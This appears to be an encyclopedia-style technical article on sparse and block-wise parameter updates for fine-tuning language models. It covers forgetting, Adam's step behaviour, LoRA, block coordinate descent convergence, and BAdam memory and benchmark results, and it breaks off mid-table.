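# Sparse and partial parameter updates in fine-tuning

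## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the Adam optimiser

At each training step, sparse and partial parameter updates change only some of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. In language models, they are used mostly for fine-tuning, the further training of a working model on a new task or subject. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights and often damages abilities the model already had. Partial updates can save memory, and some researchers have also proposed them to limit this damage, reasoning that a model whose weights stay closer to their starting values will lose less of its earlier ability.

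### Training and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. It usually has billions of weights, most of them in large matrices, and a group of matrices makes up a layer. Training requires a loss, a single number that is high when the model predicts the training examples badly. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. One training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and then moves the weights so as to lower the loss. In plain gradient descent the rule is

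$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. A weight with a gradient a thousand times larger than its neighbour's moves a thousand times as far.

*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, divides model training into three stages: pre-training for language, reasoning and general knowledge; mid-training for domain knowledge; and post-training for behaviour such as following instructions. Fine-tuning here means any training that adapts an existing model, called the starting model, to a target task. The starting model may have only been pre-trained, or it may already follow instructions. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change at every step.

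The commonest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce given answers. For prompts $x$ with answers $y$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so that each token of the answer becomes more probable given the prompt and the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning works differently: the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well.

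### What fine-tuning damages

Forgetting, the loss of ability on tasks that the starting model could do and the fine-tuning data do not cover, can be severe. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, on worked solutions to science problems. Its science score rose from 60.2 to 77.6, but its average on five general benchmarks fell from 81.0 to 55.5. The losses were very uneven. The score on HumanEval, a test of writing working code, fell from 91.5 to 36.6, while the score on school arithmetic fell only from 94.8 to 93.9. The tuned models often produced code that did not compile or ignored the output format a prompt asked for, so part of the loss may come from how they answer rather than from lost knowledge. A repair stage after training raised the general average to 70.3 but lowered the science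 score to 68.4.

Chavan and colleagues used one learning rate across methods and subjects, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from that setting. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors and searched over training settings, keeping the checkpoint that did best on the target task. Accuracy on the new facts rose from 53.5 to 83.5, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, still fell by 19.6 points. Lowering the learning rate reduced the average drop across four benchmarks from 9.6 points to 1.5, but the model then reached only 65.8 on the target task. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an even larger average drop in general ability, of 33.2 points.

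How much forgetting an experiment finds also depends on what it tests. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tuned an 80-billion-weight Qwen model on legal data. Its scores for factual knowledge and instruction-following rose by 0.4% and 0.7%, so testing only those would have shown no forgetting, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Across seven models, *CapTrack* found the most damage after SFT and less after preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

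A method can always forget less by learning less, so a fair comparison needs scores for both the target task and retained general ability. The Pareto front is the set of results in which neither score can rise without the other falling. In the invented-authors experiment, full fine-tuning scored 83.5 on the target task and lost 9.6 points of general ability on average. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights gave the same 83.5 with a loss of 5.4, so full fine-tuning is not on the front. Prashant and colleagues propose cutting the learning rate whenever the loss on a batch is high. Their method scored 83.3 and gained 0.1 points of general ability. Both it and the penalty are on the front because neither is better on both scores, though few users would give up 5.5 points of general ability for 0.2 on the target task.

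### Near and distant solutions

A large network has far more weights than it needs to fit a typical fine-tuning dataset, and many different settings of those weights fit it about equally well. Some of these settings are much closer to the starting model than others. This raises the questions of whether training can reach one of the close settings and whether the model would then keep more of its old abilities.

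Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MoFO*, fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-160M, with two optimisers, Adam and Lion. Both reached a similar loss on the new task, but the Adam solution was only about a fifth as far from the starting weights, and its loss on pre-training text rose less. The two optimisers also differ in other ways, so the experiment cannot settle whether distance caused the extra forgetting. The result led Chen and colleagues to try block coordinate descent, which updates one part of the weights at a time and holds the rest fixed. They expected smaller moves at each step to produce a smaller move overall. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because many small moves of different weights can still add up to a large one.

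The history of this idea runs through continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, argued that surplus weights make it likely that a solution to a new task B exists near the solution already found for an old task A. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

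$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the value of weight $i$ in the old solution, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ estimates how much the old task depends on weight $i$. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value, more strongly where the weight matters more. On handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task, an equal pull on all weights protected the old task but left too little freedom to learn the new one. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, nevertheless recommended the equal version, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, as the standard baseline for fine-tuning image networks, where $\theta_0$ is the starting model. They compared it with ordinary weight decay, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, which pulls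 weights towards zero and so may pull them away from useful starting values. They also tried a penalty on absolute differences, which encourages some weights to stay exactly at their starting values.

Chen and colleagues stress a practical drawback of penalties, which is that training must keep a second copy of the starting weights in memory. A penalty on the model's outputs does not reliably do better. Chavan and colleagues added one based on KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, while tuning on financial questions. At the highest strength they tried, the general-benchmark average was 10.6, against 23.6 with no penalty, and the target score was also lower.

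### How Adam takes a step

Most language-model training uses Adam or a close variant of it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it to give each weight its own step size, calculated from that weight's recent gradients. For every weight it keeps two running averages, or moments, which both begin at zero. The first moment, also known as momentum, averages the gradients:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

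The second moment averages their squares:

$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Since both averages start from zero, they are too small at first. Adam corrects this bias by dividing each by the total weight it has so far given to real gradients:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

Then it moves the weight:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

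The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. All four lines apply to each weight separately.

Now take the first step. With $m_0 = v_0 = 0$, the averages are $m_1 = (1-\beta_1) g_1$ and $v_1 = (1-\beta_2) g_1^2$. Bias correction cancels the factors in front, leaving $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$. The change in the weight is therefore

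$$-\eta\,\frac{g_1}{|g_1|+\epsilon} \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(g_1)$$

Adam's first step depends on the sign of the gradient but barely on its size. With a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent moves a weight with a gradient of 2 by 0.002, and a weight with a gradient of 0.0002 by 0.0000002, ten thousand times less. Adam moves both by almost exactly 0.001. A weight whose gradient is zero doesn't move, and one whose gradient is about as small as $\epsilon$ takes a shorter step. Many training runs start with a very low learning rate and raise it gradually, but that shortens the first step equally for all weights.

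After the first step, the moves are less uniform. The ratio $\hat m_t/\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ stays near 1 or −1 for a weight whose gradients keep pointing the same way, and falls towards zero when they keep changing sign and cancel out. Kingma and Ba loosely call it a signal-to-noise ratio. Multiplying every gradient by 100 still makes no difference, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. The learning rate remains an approximate ceiling on how far a weight can move in one step. A notable exception is a weight that receives a gradient after a long run of zeros, which can move by $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the learning rate, or about 3.2 times with the usual settings.

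A step of plain gradient descent mostly changes the weights with large gradients, so skipping the weights with tiny gradients hardly shortens it. Adam's first step changes all the weights with appreciable gradients equally, so freezing any half of them halves the squared length of the step. An argument about partial updates that holds for gradient descent may therefore fail for Adam.

### LoRA and three meanings of "sparse"

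The best-known way to train fewer numbers is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and add a trainable product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's first prediction is the same as the starting model's. Adam stores its two moments only for the numbers being trained, which saves a lot of memory. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

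LoRA often learns as well as full fine-tuning. In the experiments of Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), it matched full fine-tuning on small and medium SFT datasets and fell behind when the data exceeded what the added matrices could hold. In reinforcement learning, it matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. The paper's explanation is that a right-or-wrong score carries about one bit per answer, so a run with 320,000 scored answers supplies far less information than the three million numbers in a rank-1 LoRA could store. These comparisons tuned the learning rate separately for each condition, and LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning.

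LoRA trains few parameters, but its update to the weights is not sparse. The product $BA$ generally has no zero entries, even at rank 1, so training may change every entry of the weight matrix.

Researchers use "sparse" for at least three other things, which are easy to confuse. One is an update that changes a small subset of weights at each step, with the subset changing as training goes on. For example, the optimiser of Chen and colleagues groups weights into blocks, such as one matrix, and at every step updates only the entries with the largest momentum in each block. The update fraction, the share of weights that change in a single step, can be small even if nearly all the weights have changed by the end of training. If each step picked 5% of the weights at random, 100 steps would reach more than 99% of them.

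Fine-tuning can also update the same subset of weights throughout the run and leave the rest at their starting values. Hu and colleagues compare against two such methods, one that trains only the last two layers and one that trains only the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. In results they quote from earlier work, training only the 0.1 million biases of the 125-million-weight RoBERTa model gave an average score of 85.2 on a set of language tests, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning.

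Finally, "sparse" can describe the difference between the finished model and the starting model, when most weights end up with their starting values even though all of them could change during training. Chavan and colleagues cite a finding of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which the changes fell within relatively small parts of the network. A sparse difference doesn't show how many weights changed at any one step, since a weight can change and later return to its starting value.

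## How block coordinate descent works and when it converges

Block coordinate descent minimises a function of many variables, such as a training loss, by splitting the variables into blocks and updating one block after another to reduce the function's value. Wright (2015) writes in *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* that the method is as old as optimisation itself and that specialists long neglected it, perhaps because it seemed crude.

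In the classical version, each step finds the best value of one block given all the others. For a function $f$ of $N$ blocks, a step on block $s$ sets

$$x_s \leftarrow \arg\min_{x_s} f(x_1,\dots,x_s,\dots,x_N)$$

A version that needs less computation takes one gradient step on the block, $x_s \leftarrow x_s - \alpha \nabla_s f(x)$, where $\nabla_s f$ is the block's part of the gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size.

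### Coupling in a two-variable example

Block coordinate descent can minimize $f(x,y) = x^2 + xy + y^2 - 3x$ by treating each variable as its own block, starting from (0, 0). With $y$ at 0, the function is $x^2 - 3x$, which is lowest at $x = 1.5$. With $x$ at 1.5, the best $y$ is −0.75. In general, the best $x$ is $(3-y)/2$ and the best $y$ is $-x/2$, so a second sweep gives (1.875, −0.9375) and a third gives about (1.969, −0.984). The points approach the minimum at (2, −1), and each sweep cuts the remaining distance to a quarter.

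One sweep isn't enough because the $xy$ term makes the best value of each variable depend on the other, so after $y$ changes, $x$ is slightly off again. If the term is $c\,xy$ instead, with $c$ between 0 and 2, each sweep multiplies the distance to the minimum by $c^2/4$. When $c = 0$, the variables are independent and one sweep reaches the minimum. When $c = 1.8$, the factor is 0.81, and it takes eleven sweeps to cut the distance tenfold.

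This dependence between blocks is called coupling. Wright measures it with the ratio $L_{\text{full}}/L$, where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the largest curvature (how fast the slope changes) in any direction and $L$ is the largest curvature along any single variable. For a convex quadratic function of $n$ variables, the ratio lies between 1 and $n$, and it is higher when the variables depend more on each other. In the example, it is $1 + c/2$.

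Strong coupling slows ordinary gradient descent too. With $c = 1.8$, a full gradient step of the standard size $1/L_{\text{full}}$ removes only about 5% of the error in the slowest direction, while a sweep of exact block steps removes 19%. Block coordinate descent can therefore be the better choice if a sweep takes about as much computation as one full gradient.

### Cyclic, random and greedy orders

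The cyclic rule visits the blocks in a fixed order, so choosing a block takes no computation. The random rule picks a block at random at each step, which takes almost no computation. Greedy selection, or the Gauss-Southwell rule, picks the block with the largest gradient, which generally requires computing the whole gradient. If each variable interacts with at most $d$ others, however, a program can keep all the gradients in a sorted structure and update only the few that change, which takes time on the order of $d \log n$ per step.

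In the two-variable example, greedy selection starts with $x$ because the gradient at (0, 0) is (−3, 0). Minimizing over $x$ makes the partial derivative in $x$ zero, so the greedy rule picks $y$ next, and from then on it matches the cyclic order. Half the time, the random rule picks the variable it has just minimized over, and that step changes nothing.

Nesterov (2010), in *Efficiency of coordinate descent methods on huge-scale optimization problems*, proved how fast the random rule converges on convex functions. The argument is short for single variables. A gradient step of size $1/L$ on variable $i$ lowers $f$ by at least $(\nabla_i f)^2/2L$. Averaged over a random choice among $n$ variables, the decrease is at least $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2/2nL$. If $f$ is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, then $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$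 is at least $2\mu(f - f^*)$, where $f^*$ is the minimum. Each step therefore shrinks the expected gap to the minimum by a factor of

$$1 - \frac{\mu}{nL}$$

or better. Without strong convexity the gap still falls, but only in proportion to $n/k$ after $k$ steps.

The same argument gives greedy selection the same rate, since the largest squared gradient is at least the average. Greedy selection requires more computation per step, but in practice it often needs far fewer steps than random selection. Nutini, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Coordinate Descent Converges Faster with the Gauss-Southwell Rule Than Random Selection*, explained the difference by measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes. The factor becomes $1 - \mu_1/L$, where $\mu_1$ is the strong convexity under that measure and lies between $\mu/n$ and $\mu$. By this analysis, greedy selection is between one and $n$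 times as fast per step as random selection.

For independent variables with curvatures $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, Nutini and colleagues show that $\mu_1 = 1/\sum_i (1/\lambda_i)$, which determines where $\mu_1$ falls in that range. Greedy selection helps most when one variable has much lower curvature than the others. With 100 variables, if one has curvature 1 and the rest have curvature 1,000, its guaranteed rate is about 91 times better than that of random selection. If one has curvature 1,000 and the rest have curvature 1, it gains almost nothing.

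The cyclic rule has the weakest guarantee, with a worst-case bound roughly $n$ times worse than the random rule's. In Wright's tests on quadratic functions, the two rules often performed alike, but the cyclic rule was ten or more times slower in many of the harder settings. Shuffling the variables and visiting each once was usually faster than drawing them independently at random, though rarely more than twice as fast.

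### When the method fails to settle

The classical convergence guarantees are weaker without convexity. *Convergence of a Block Coordinate Descent Method for Nondifferentiable Minimization* (Tseng, 2001) studies exact minimisation over $N$ blocks in cyclic order. Suppose that $f$ is smooth and that the set of points where $f$ is no higher than at the start is closed and bounded. If $f$ also has at most one minimum in each of $N-2$ of the blocks, then every limit point of the positions at the end of each sweep is stationary, meaning the gradient there is zero. With two blocks, $N-2$ is zero, so no condition on minima is needed.

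Tseng also allows $f$ to have several minima within a block if $f$ is pseudoconvex in every pair of blocks among $N-1$ of the blocks. A function is pseudoconvex if a direction that does not lead downhill at first never leads to a value below the starting one.

These theorems allow sharp corners in $f$ only if each one involves a single block. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2016) gives an example from the mathematician Warga that breaks this condition, $f(x,y) = |x-y| - \min(x,y)$. At any point with $x = y$, changing either variable alone raises $f$, but raising both together lowers it. Block coordinate descent therefore stops there, even though $f$ is convex.

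The variables may not converge even when the function value does. *Curiosities and counterexamples in smooth convex optimization* (2020) constructs a smooth convex function of two variables on which the iterates of cyclic minimisation circle forever, approaching the four corners of a square.

The best-known failure comes from Powell (1973), in *On search directions for minimization algorithms*. The function has three variables:

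$$f(x) = -(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3) + \sum_{i=1}^3 (|x_i|-1)_+^2$$

where $(u)_+$ is $u$ if positive and zero otherwise. The best $x_1$ has the same sign as $x_2 + x_3$ and lies just outside 1 or −1 when that sum is small. For a tiny $\varepsilon$, start at $(-1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon/2,\ -1-\varepsilon/4)$. Minimising over $x_1$ flips it to $1+\varepsilon/8$, minimising over $x_2$ flips it to $-1-\varepsilon/16$, and minimising over $x_3$ flips it to $1+\varepsilon/32$. After three more flips the signs are back where they began, and the cycle repeats for ever with $f$ close to 1. Far lower values are available, since $f(t,t,t) = 3 - 6t$ for any $t$ above 1. (Wright gives (1, 1, 1) as a minimiser, but the function keeps falling beyond it.)

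At the corners that the cycle approaches, two of the variables cancel, so every value of the third between −1 and 1 is equally good. This violates the single-minimum condition. Tseng's other condition also fails, because the function is convex in each variable separately but not in pairs of variables.

The cycle is easy to break. Near (1, 1, −1), the cyclic order has just updated $x_1$ and updates $x_2$ next. If a random rule picks $x_3$ instead, $x_3$ jumps to about 2 and $f$ drops from about 1 to about −4. At every corner of the cycle, one of the three choices breaks the cycle this way. *On complexity and convergence of high-order coordinate descent algorithms* (2020) notes that small perturbations break the cycle in all but one of Powell's examples, and that requiring each step to lower $f$ by enough relative to its length also prevents it. The method also converges on Powell's function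 if it takes gradient steps or penalizes moving the block far in one step. In *A Unified Convergence Analysis of Block Successive Minimization Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (2012), Razaviyayn, Hong and Luo argued for such inexact steps in general, saying that solving every block exactly to a unique minimum is often too strict a requirement.

### Which conditions a neural network breaks

Powell's cycle matters little for neural networks, because nobody minimises the loss exactly over each layer. But their training violates most of the other conditions for convergence. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each, $a$ and $b$, that should output 1 when given 1 has the loss $(ab-1)^2$. This loss is convex in $a$ and in $b$ separately but not jointly, and when $a$ is zero, every value of $b$ gives the same loss. The point (0, 0) is stationary but has a loss of 1, while the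 minimum is 0, so convergence to a stationary point doesn't guarantee a low loss.

Noise is a further difficulty, because a step that lowers the loss on one small batch can raise it overall. In random coordinate descent with exact gradients, the randomness disappears near a minimum because every part of the gradient goes to zero, but batch noise may not disappear. Adam also breaks the link between gradient size and step size that the proofs above depend on.

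*BAdam* (Luo, Yu and Li, 2024) runs Adam on one block at a time. The paper proves that a full pass over the blocks lowers the loss, but only when the gradients have no noise. *MISA* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that allows for noise, Adam and several consecutive updates to the same block. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of block updates. Like other guarantees for non-convex losses, it shows only that training reaches a nearly flat point. None of these theorems bounds how far that point lies from the starting model, the distance that matters for forgetting.

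### What backpropagation leaves to save

Classical coordinate descent is useful when computing one variable's derivative takes much less work than computing the whole gradient. Nesterov gives the example of minimising $\tfrac12\lVert Ax-b\rVert^2$. A program can store the vector $Ax-b$ and, when one variable changes, update it by adding a multiple of one column of $A$. If $A$ has a thousand columns with the same number of nonzero entries, a step takes about a thousandth of the computation of a full gradient.

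Neural networks have no comparable shortcut. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute their gradients, runs the input forwards through the layers and then carries an error signal back from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it combines the signal with the layer's input to get the gradient for the weights. One forward and one backward pass give every gradient and take only a few times as much computation as the loss alone. Nesterov observed that, for functions like this, it seems "no room is left" for coordinate descent. Updating 32 blocks in turn, each with a fresh gradient, takes 32 forward passes, while a full update takes one. Greedy selection has to compute the whole gradient to choose a block, and then discards most of it.

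The backward pass can still save computation by stopping at the lowest layer that is training. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves that freezing the first $k$ of $L$ layers shortens the backward pass from $2L$ steps to $2(L-k)$. The forward pass still runs through every layer. Luo and colleagues count the effect over a full cycle of $D$ blocks, each a group of consecutive layers that trains on $K$ batches. The error signal crosses $KD(D+1)/2$ blocks, compared with $KD^2$ when all blocks train together on the same data. For 32 blocks, that is 48% fewer crossings. The frozen layers above the active block must still pass the signal down, but they don't need weight gradients.

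The larger saving is in memory. Luo and colleagues estimate that full fine-tuning with Adam takes about 18 gigabytes per billion weights, not counting the intermediate values that backpropagation stores. Training one of $D$ equal blocks at a time takes $2 + 16/D$ gigabytes per billion. An eight-billion-weight model split into 32 blocks therefore needs 20 gigabytes instead of 144. Liu and colleagues point out that freezing layers also saves some of the memory for intermediate values.

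All this depends on which weights make up a block. A mask that picks 5% of the entries in every matrix includes weights in the first layer, so the backward pass has to run through every layer.

### Fresh gradients and cross-curvature

Updating blocks in turn could still be worth the extra computation if the fresher gradients lowered the loss more. *Predicting Block-Coordinate Performance via Cross-Curvature* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares a sequential sweep, which computes each block's gradient after updating the previous blocks, with a simultaneous step, which computes all the gradients from the same weights. Ordinary backpropagation gives a simultaneous step because, although it works through the layers in order, no weights change until it has finished.

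From the same starting point and with learning rate $\eta$, the sequential loss minus the simultaneous loss is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,C_{\text{cross}}, \qquad C_{\text{cross}} = 2\sum_{i<j} g_i^\top H_{ij}\, g_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of block $i$ and $H_{ij}$ describes how moving block $j$ changes that gradient. A negative cross-curvature favours the sequential sweep and a positive one favours the simultaneous step. The order of the blocks within one sweep makes no difference at this level of accuracy.

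The two-variable function from earlier shows both cases. At (0, 1) the gradients are −2 and 2 and $H_{12}$ is 1, so the cross-curvature is −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the simultaneous step reaches a value of 0.240 and the sequential sweep reaches 0.204. Moving $x$ first steepens the slope in $y$, so $y$ moves further. At (0, −1) the gradients are −4 and −2 and the cross-curvature is 16. Moving $x$ first flattens the slope in $y$, and the simultaneous step reaches a lower value (−0.72) than the sequential sweep (−0.67).

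Over many steps the two methods diverge, so Zhu and colleagues extend the formula to add up the effects of earlier steps. They tested it over 500 sweeps on an eight-layer network, an image model shared between three clients, and LoRA on a small language model. It correctly identified the method with the lower loss in 98.0%, 83.4% and 97.6% of sweeps. These figures are less impressive given that always choosing the sequential method would have been right in 91.0%, 94.4% and 85.0% of sweeps, which beats the formula on the shared image model. The formula did detect reversals, such as one in the eight-layer network, where the simultaneous method led for 45 sweeps before falling behind, though it placed that change ten sweeps too late.

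The formula needs gradients and curvatures from the training runs, so it is more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one. The comparison is also per sweep, although a sequential sweep needs a new gradient for every block. The tests used plain gradient descent on 8 to 256 fixed examples per model or client. Zhu and colleagues leave batch noise, momentum and adaptive step sizes such as Adam's to later work.

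## Running Adam on one block at a time

BAdam, developed by Luo and colleagues, runs Adam on one block for a while, then freezes that block and moves to the next. They designed it to save memory, so that a single consumer graphics card could fine-tune a model with eight billion weights. Their results also provide evidence about how well partial updates learn a new task. From these results, they suggest that block-wise training preserves more of a model's general knowledge.

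### The BAdam algorithm

Most language models are stacks of near-identical transformer layers, and BAdam treats each layer as a block. This gives 32 blocks for Llama 3-8B and 80 for Llama 3-70B. Training repeats this cycle:

1. Put the $D$ blocks in a new random order.
2. Make the first block active and set both of its Adam moments to zero.
3. Take $K$ Adam steps on the active block, each with a new batch of data, while the other blocks keep their latest values.
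4. Delete the block's gradient and moments, and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next block until every block has had a turn.

The embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the output layer, which produces the next-token probabilities, stay frozen throughout.

$K$ is the only setting that Adam doesn't already have. Luo and colleagues suggest $n/(BD)$ for $n$ training examples and a batch size of $B$, kept between 50 and 100 steps. If $K$ is too small, Adam has too few steps to make progress on a block, and if it is too large, training may over-optimise one block before the others have moved. On Llama 3-8B, values from 10 to 200 gave similar training losses. The order in which the blocks were trained (first layer to last, last to first, or random) also made little difference by the end.

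Luo and colleagues delete Adam's moments partly because they would be out of date by the block's next turn. Adam therefore restarts on each turn, and its first step moves every weight with an appreciable gradient by about the full learning rate. Some later methods keep the moments.

Block-wise training gives each weight far fewer updates than full fine-tuning on the same data. One of the paper's datasets, Alpaca-GPT4, has 52,000 examples, or 3,250 batches of 16. With 32 blocks and $K = 100$, a cycle takes 3,200 batches, just under one epoch (a full pass through the data). After three epochs, each weight has had about 300 updates, compared with 9,750 in full fine-tuning. The learning rate roughly limits how far Adam can move a weight in one step, so if both methods use the same learning rate, block-wise training can move each weight only about 1/32 as far in total.

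### Where the memory goes

The memory estimate depends on how many bytes each number takes. Mixed-precision training, the usual method, runs the model with 16-bit weights (two bytes each) but computes the updates with 32-bit numbers (four bytes each). A billion weights at one byte each take one gigabyte, so a model with $M$ billion weights needs:

- $2M$ gigabytes for the 16-bit weights
- $4M$ for a 32-bit copy of the weights, which can record changes too small for 16 bits
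- $4M$ for the gradient
- $8M$ for Adam's two moments

The total is $18M$. BAdam keeps the 16-bit weights of the whole model but needs the other $16M$ only for the active block, so with $D$ equal blocks it needs

$$2M + \frac{16M}{D}$$

In the earlier example of eight billion weights in 32 blocks, Adam's 144 gigabytes break down into 16 + 32 + 32 + 64 and BAdam's 20 into 16 + 4. The model itself takes up 16 of BAdam's 20 gigabytes, so splitting it into 64 blocks would save only another two.

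In practice, BAdam used 23.5 gigabytes on Llama 3-8B, just under the limit of a 24-gigabyte card. The formula leaves out the intermediate values that backpropagation stores, whose number grows with batch size and input length. The measurement used two examples at a time, each up to 728 tokens long. LoRA at rank 8 used 22.3 gigabytes, and at rank 100 it ran out of memory.

The formula also assumes that all blocks are the same size. In *ChunkFT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran BAdam on Llama 2-7B with 34 blocks, two more than the number of transformer layers. With a batch size of eight, memory use varied between 37.6 and 58.9 gigabytes, largely because the blocks differed in size. Luo and colleagues measured 21.8 gigabytes for the same model and batch size, but they used shorter inputs and trained only the transformer layers. ChunkFT divides the weights into pieces that need equal amounts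 of memory, splitting matrices where necessary. Its memory use stayed between 26.3 and 26.7 gigabytes. Between turns, it moves each piece's moments to the computer's main memory instead of deleting them.

### Time per batch and time per update

With 32 blocks, the error signal crosses 48% fewer blocks under BAdam than under full fine-tuning on the same data. Luo and colleagues timed single backward passes on Llama 3-8B to check the effect. A pass took 0.64 seconds with every layer training, 0.33 seconds with only the first, and 0.03 seconds with only the last. When only the first layer is training, the signal still travels through the whole model, so the saving of nearly half comes from not computing weight gradients for the other layers.

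An epoch took about 2.5 hours with BAdam and 4.1 hours with LoRA. Luo and colleagues did not time full fine-tuning, which would not fit on the card. BAdam's speed advantage may depend on the software and hardware, because LoRA was faster in the *ChunkFT* experiments. There, an epoch on Llama 2-7B with one example per batch took 4,567 seconds with BAdam and 3,653 with LoRA.

These figures compare the methods on equal amounts of data, but BAdam needs much more backward computation for an equal number of updates per weight. To update every weight once, it runs a backward pass for each of its 32 blocks, and these passes cross 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 blocks in total. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a single pass that crosses 32 blocks. With $D$ blocks, the ratio is $(D+1)/2$, or 16.5 here. BAdam saves time if a few hundred updates per weight are enough, but not if thousands are needed.

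Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that ChunkFT needs about as much computation per full update as full fine-tuning. That estimate includes computing the weight gradients but leaves out carrying the error signal back to the active piece. In their measurements, ChunkFT's epochs were only 1% to 15% shorter than BAdam's.

### What an equal maths average hides

To test BAdam on a demanding task, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3-8B for three epochs on MathInstruct, a collection of 260,000 examples from 13 mathematical datasets. They then tested the model on six benchmarks, including four that resemble the training data (in-domain) and two that do not (out-of-domain).

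| Benchmark | Type | Starting model | Full fine-tuning | BAdam | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | in-domain | 25.9 | 54.5 | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| MATH | in-domain | 12.8 | 18.4 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| NumGLUE | in-domain | 34.5 | 55.4 | 53.0 | 56.9 |
| Aqua | in-domain | 22.8 | 40.5 | 42.5 | 44.9 |
| MMLU-Math | out-of-domain | 33.7 | 44.3 | 50.5 | 45.3 |
| SAT-Math | out-of-domain | 39.5 | 51.4 | 56.8 | 50.9 |
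| Average | | 28.2 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 43.3 |

BAdam's average is slightly higher than that of full fine-tuning because it does better on the two out-of-domain benchmarks, where it leads by an average of 5.8 points. On the four in-domain benchmarks, BAdam averages 39.8 and full fine-tuning 42.2. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, BAdam is 6.4 points behind and makes 78% of the gain that full fine-tuning makes. On the harder MATH problems, it makes about half the gain.

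One explanation is that BAdam fits the training data less closely and so does better on unfamiliar problems. Another is the format of the questions, since BAdam leads on all three multiple-choice benchmarks (Aqua, MMLU-Math and SAT-Math) and trails on the other three, where the model mostly has to produce its own answer. Every score is well above the starting model's, so these results don't show forgetting.

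BAdam also used a learning rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning did, $10^{-5}$ compared with $10^{-6}$, and the paper reports one run of each. Because BAdam updated each weight 1/32 as many times, the maximum distance a weight could move was still only about a third of that under full fine-tuning. A higher learning rate might have improved full fine-tuning on the in-domain benchmarks or made it overfit, so the table doesn't show which method learns more at its best setting.

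For the 70-billion-weight model, the paper compares BAdam only with LoRA. BAdam averages 62.7 and LoRA 59.0, although LoRA leads by eight points on MATH. The paper compares BAdam with full fine-tuning again on a much smaller model, RoBERTa-large, using six language-understanding tasks. BAdam averages about 73% and full fine-tuning about 74%, but BAdam is ten points ahead on one task and eleven behind on another. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the task with the ten-point lead has only 70 test questions.

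### Instruction-following and the idea of preserved knowledge

Luo and colleagues also trained models to follow instructions on the Alpaca-GPT4 data. They scored the models with MT-bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to open-ended questions out of ten. The scores below are averages over checkpoints from the three epochs.

| Model | Learning rate | Starting model | Full fine-tuning | BAdam | LoRA |
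|---|---|---|---|---|---|
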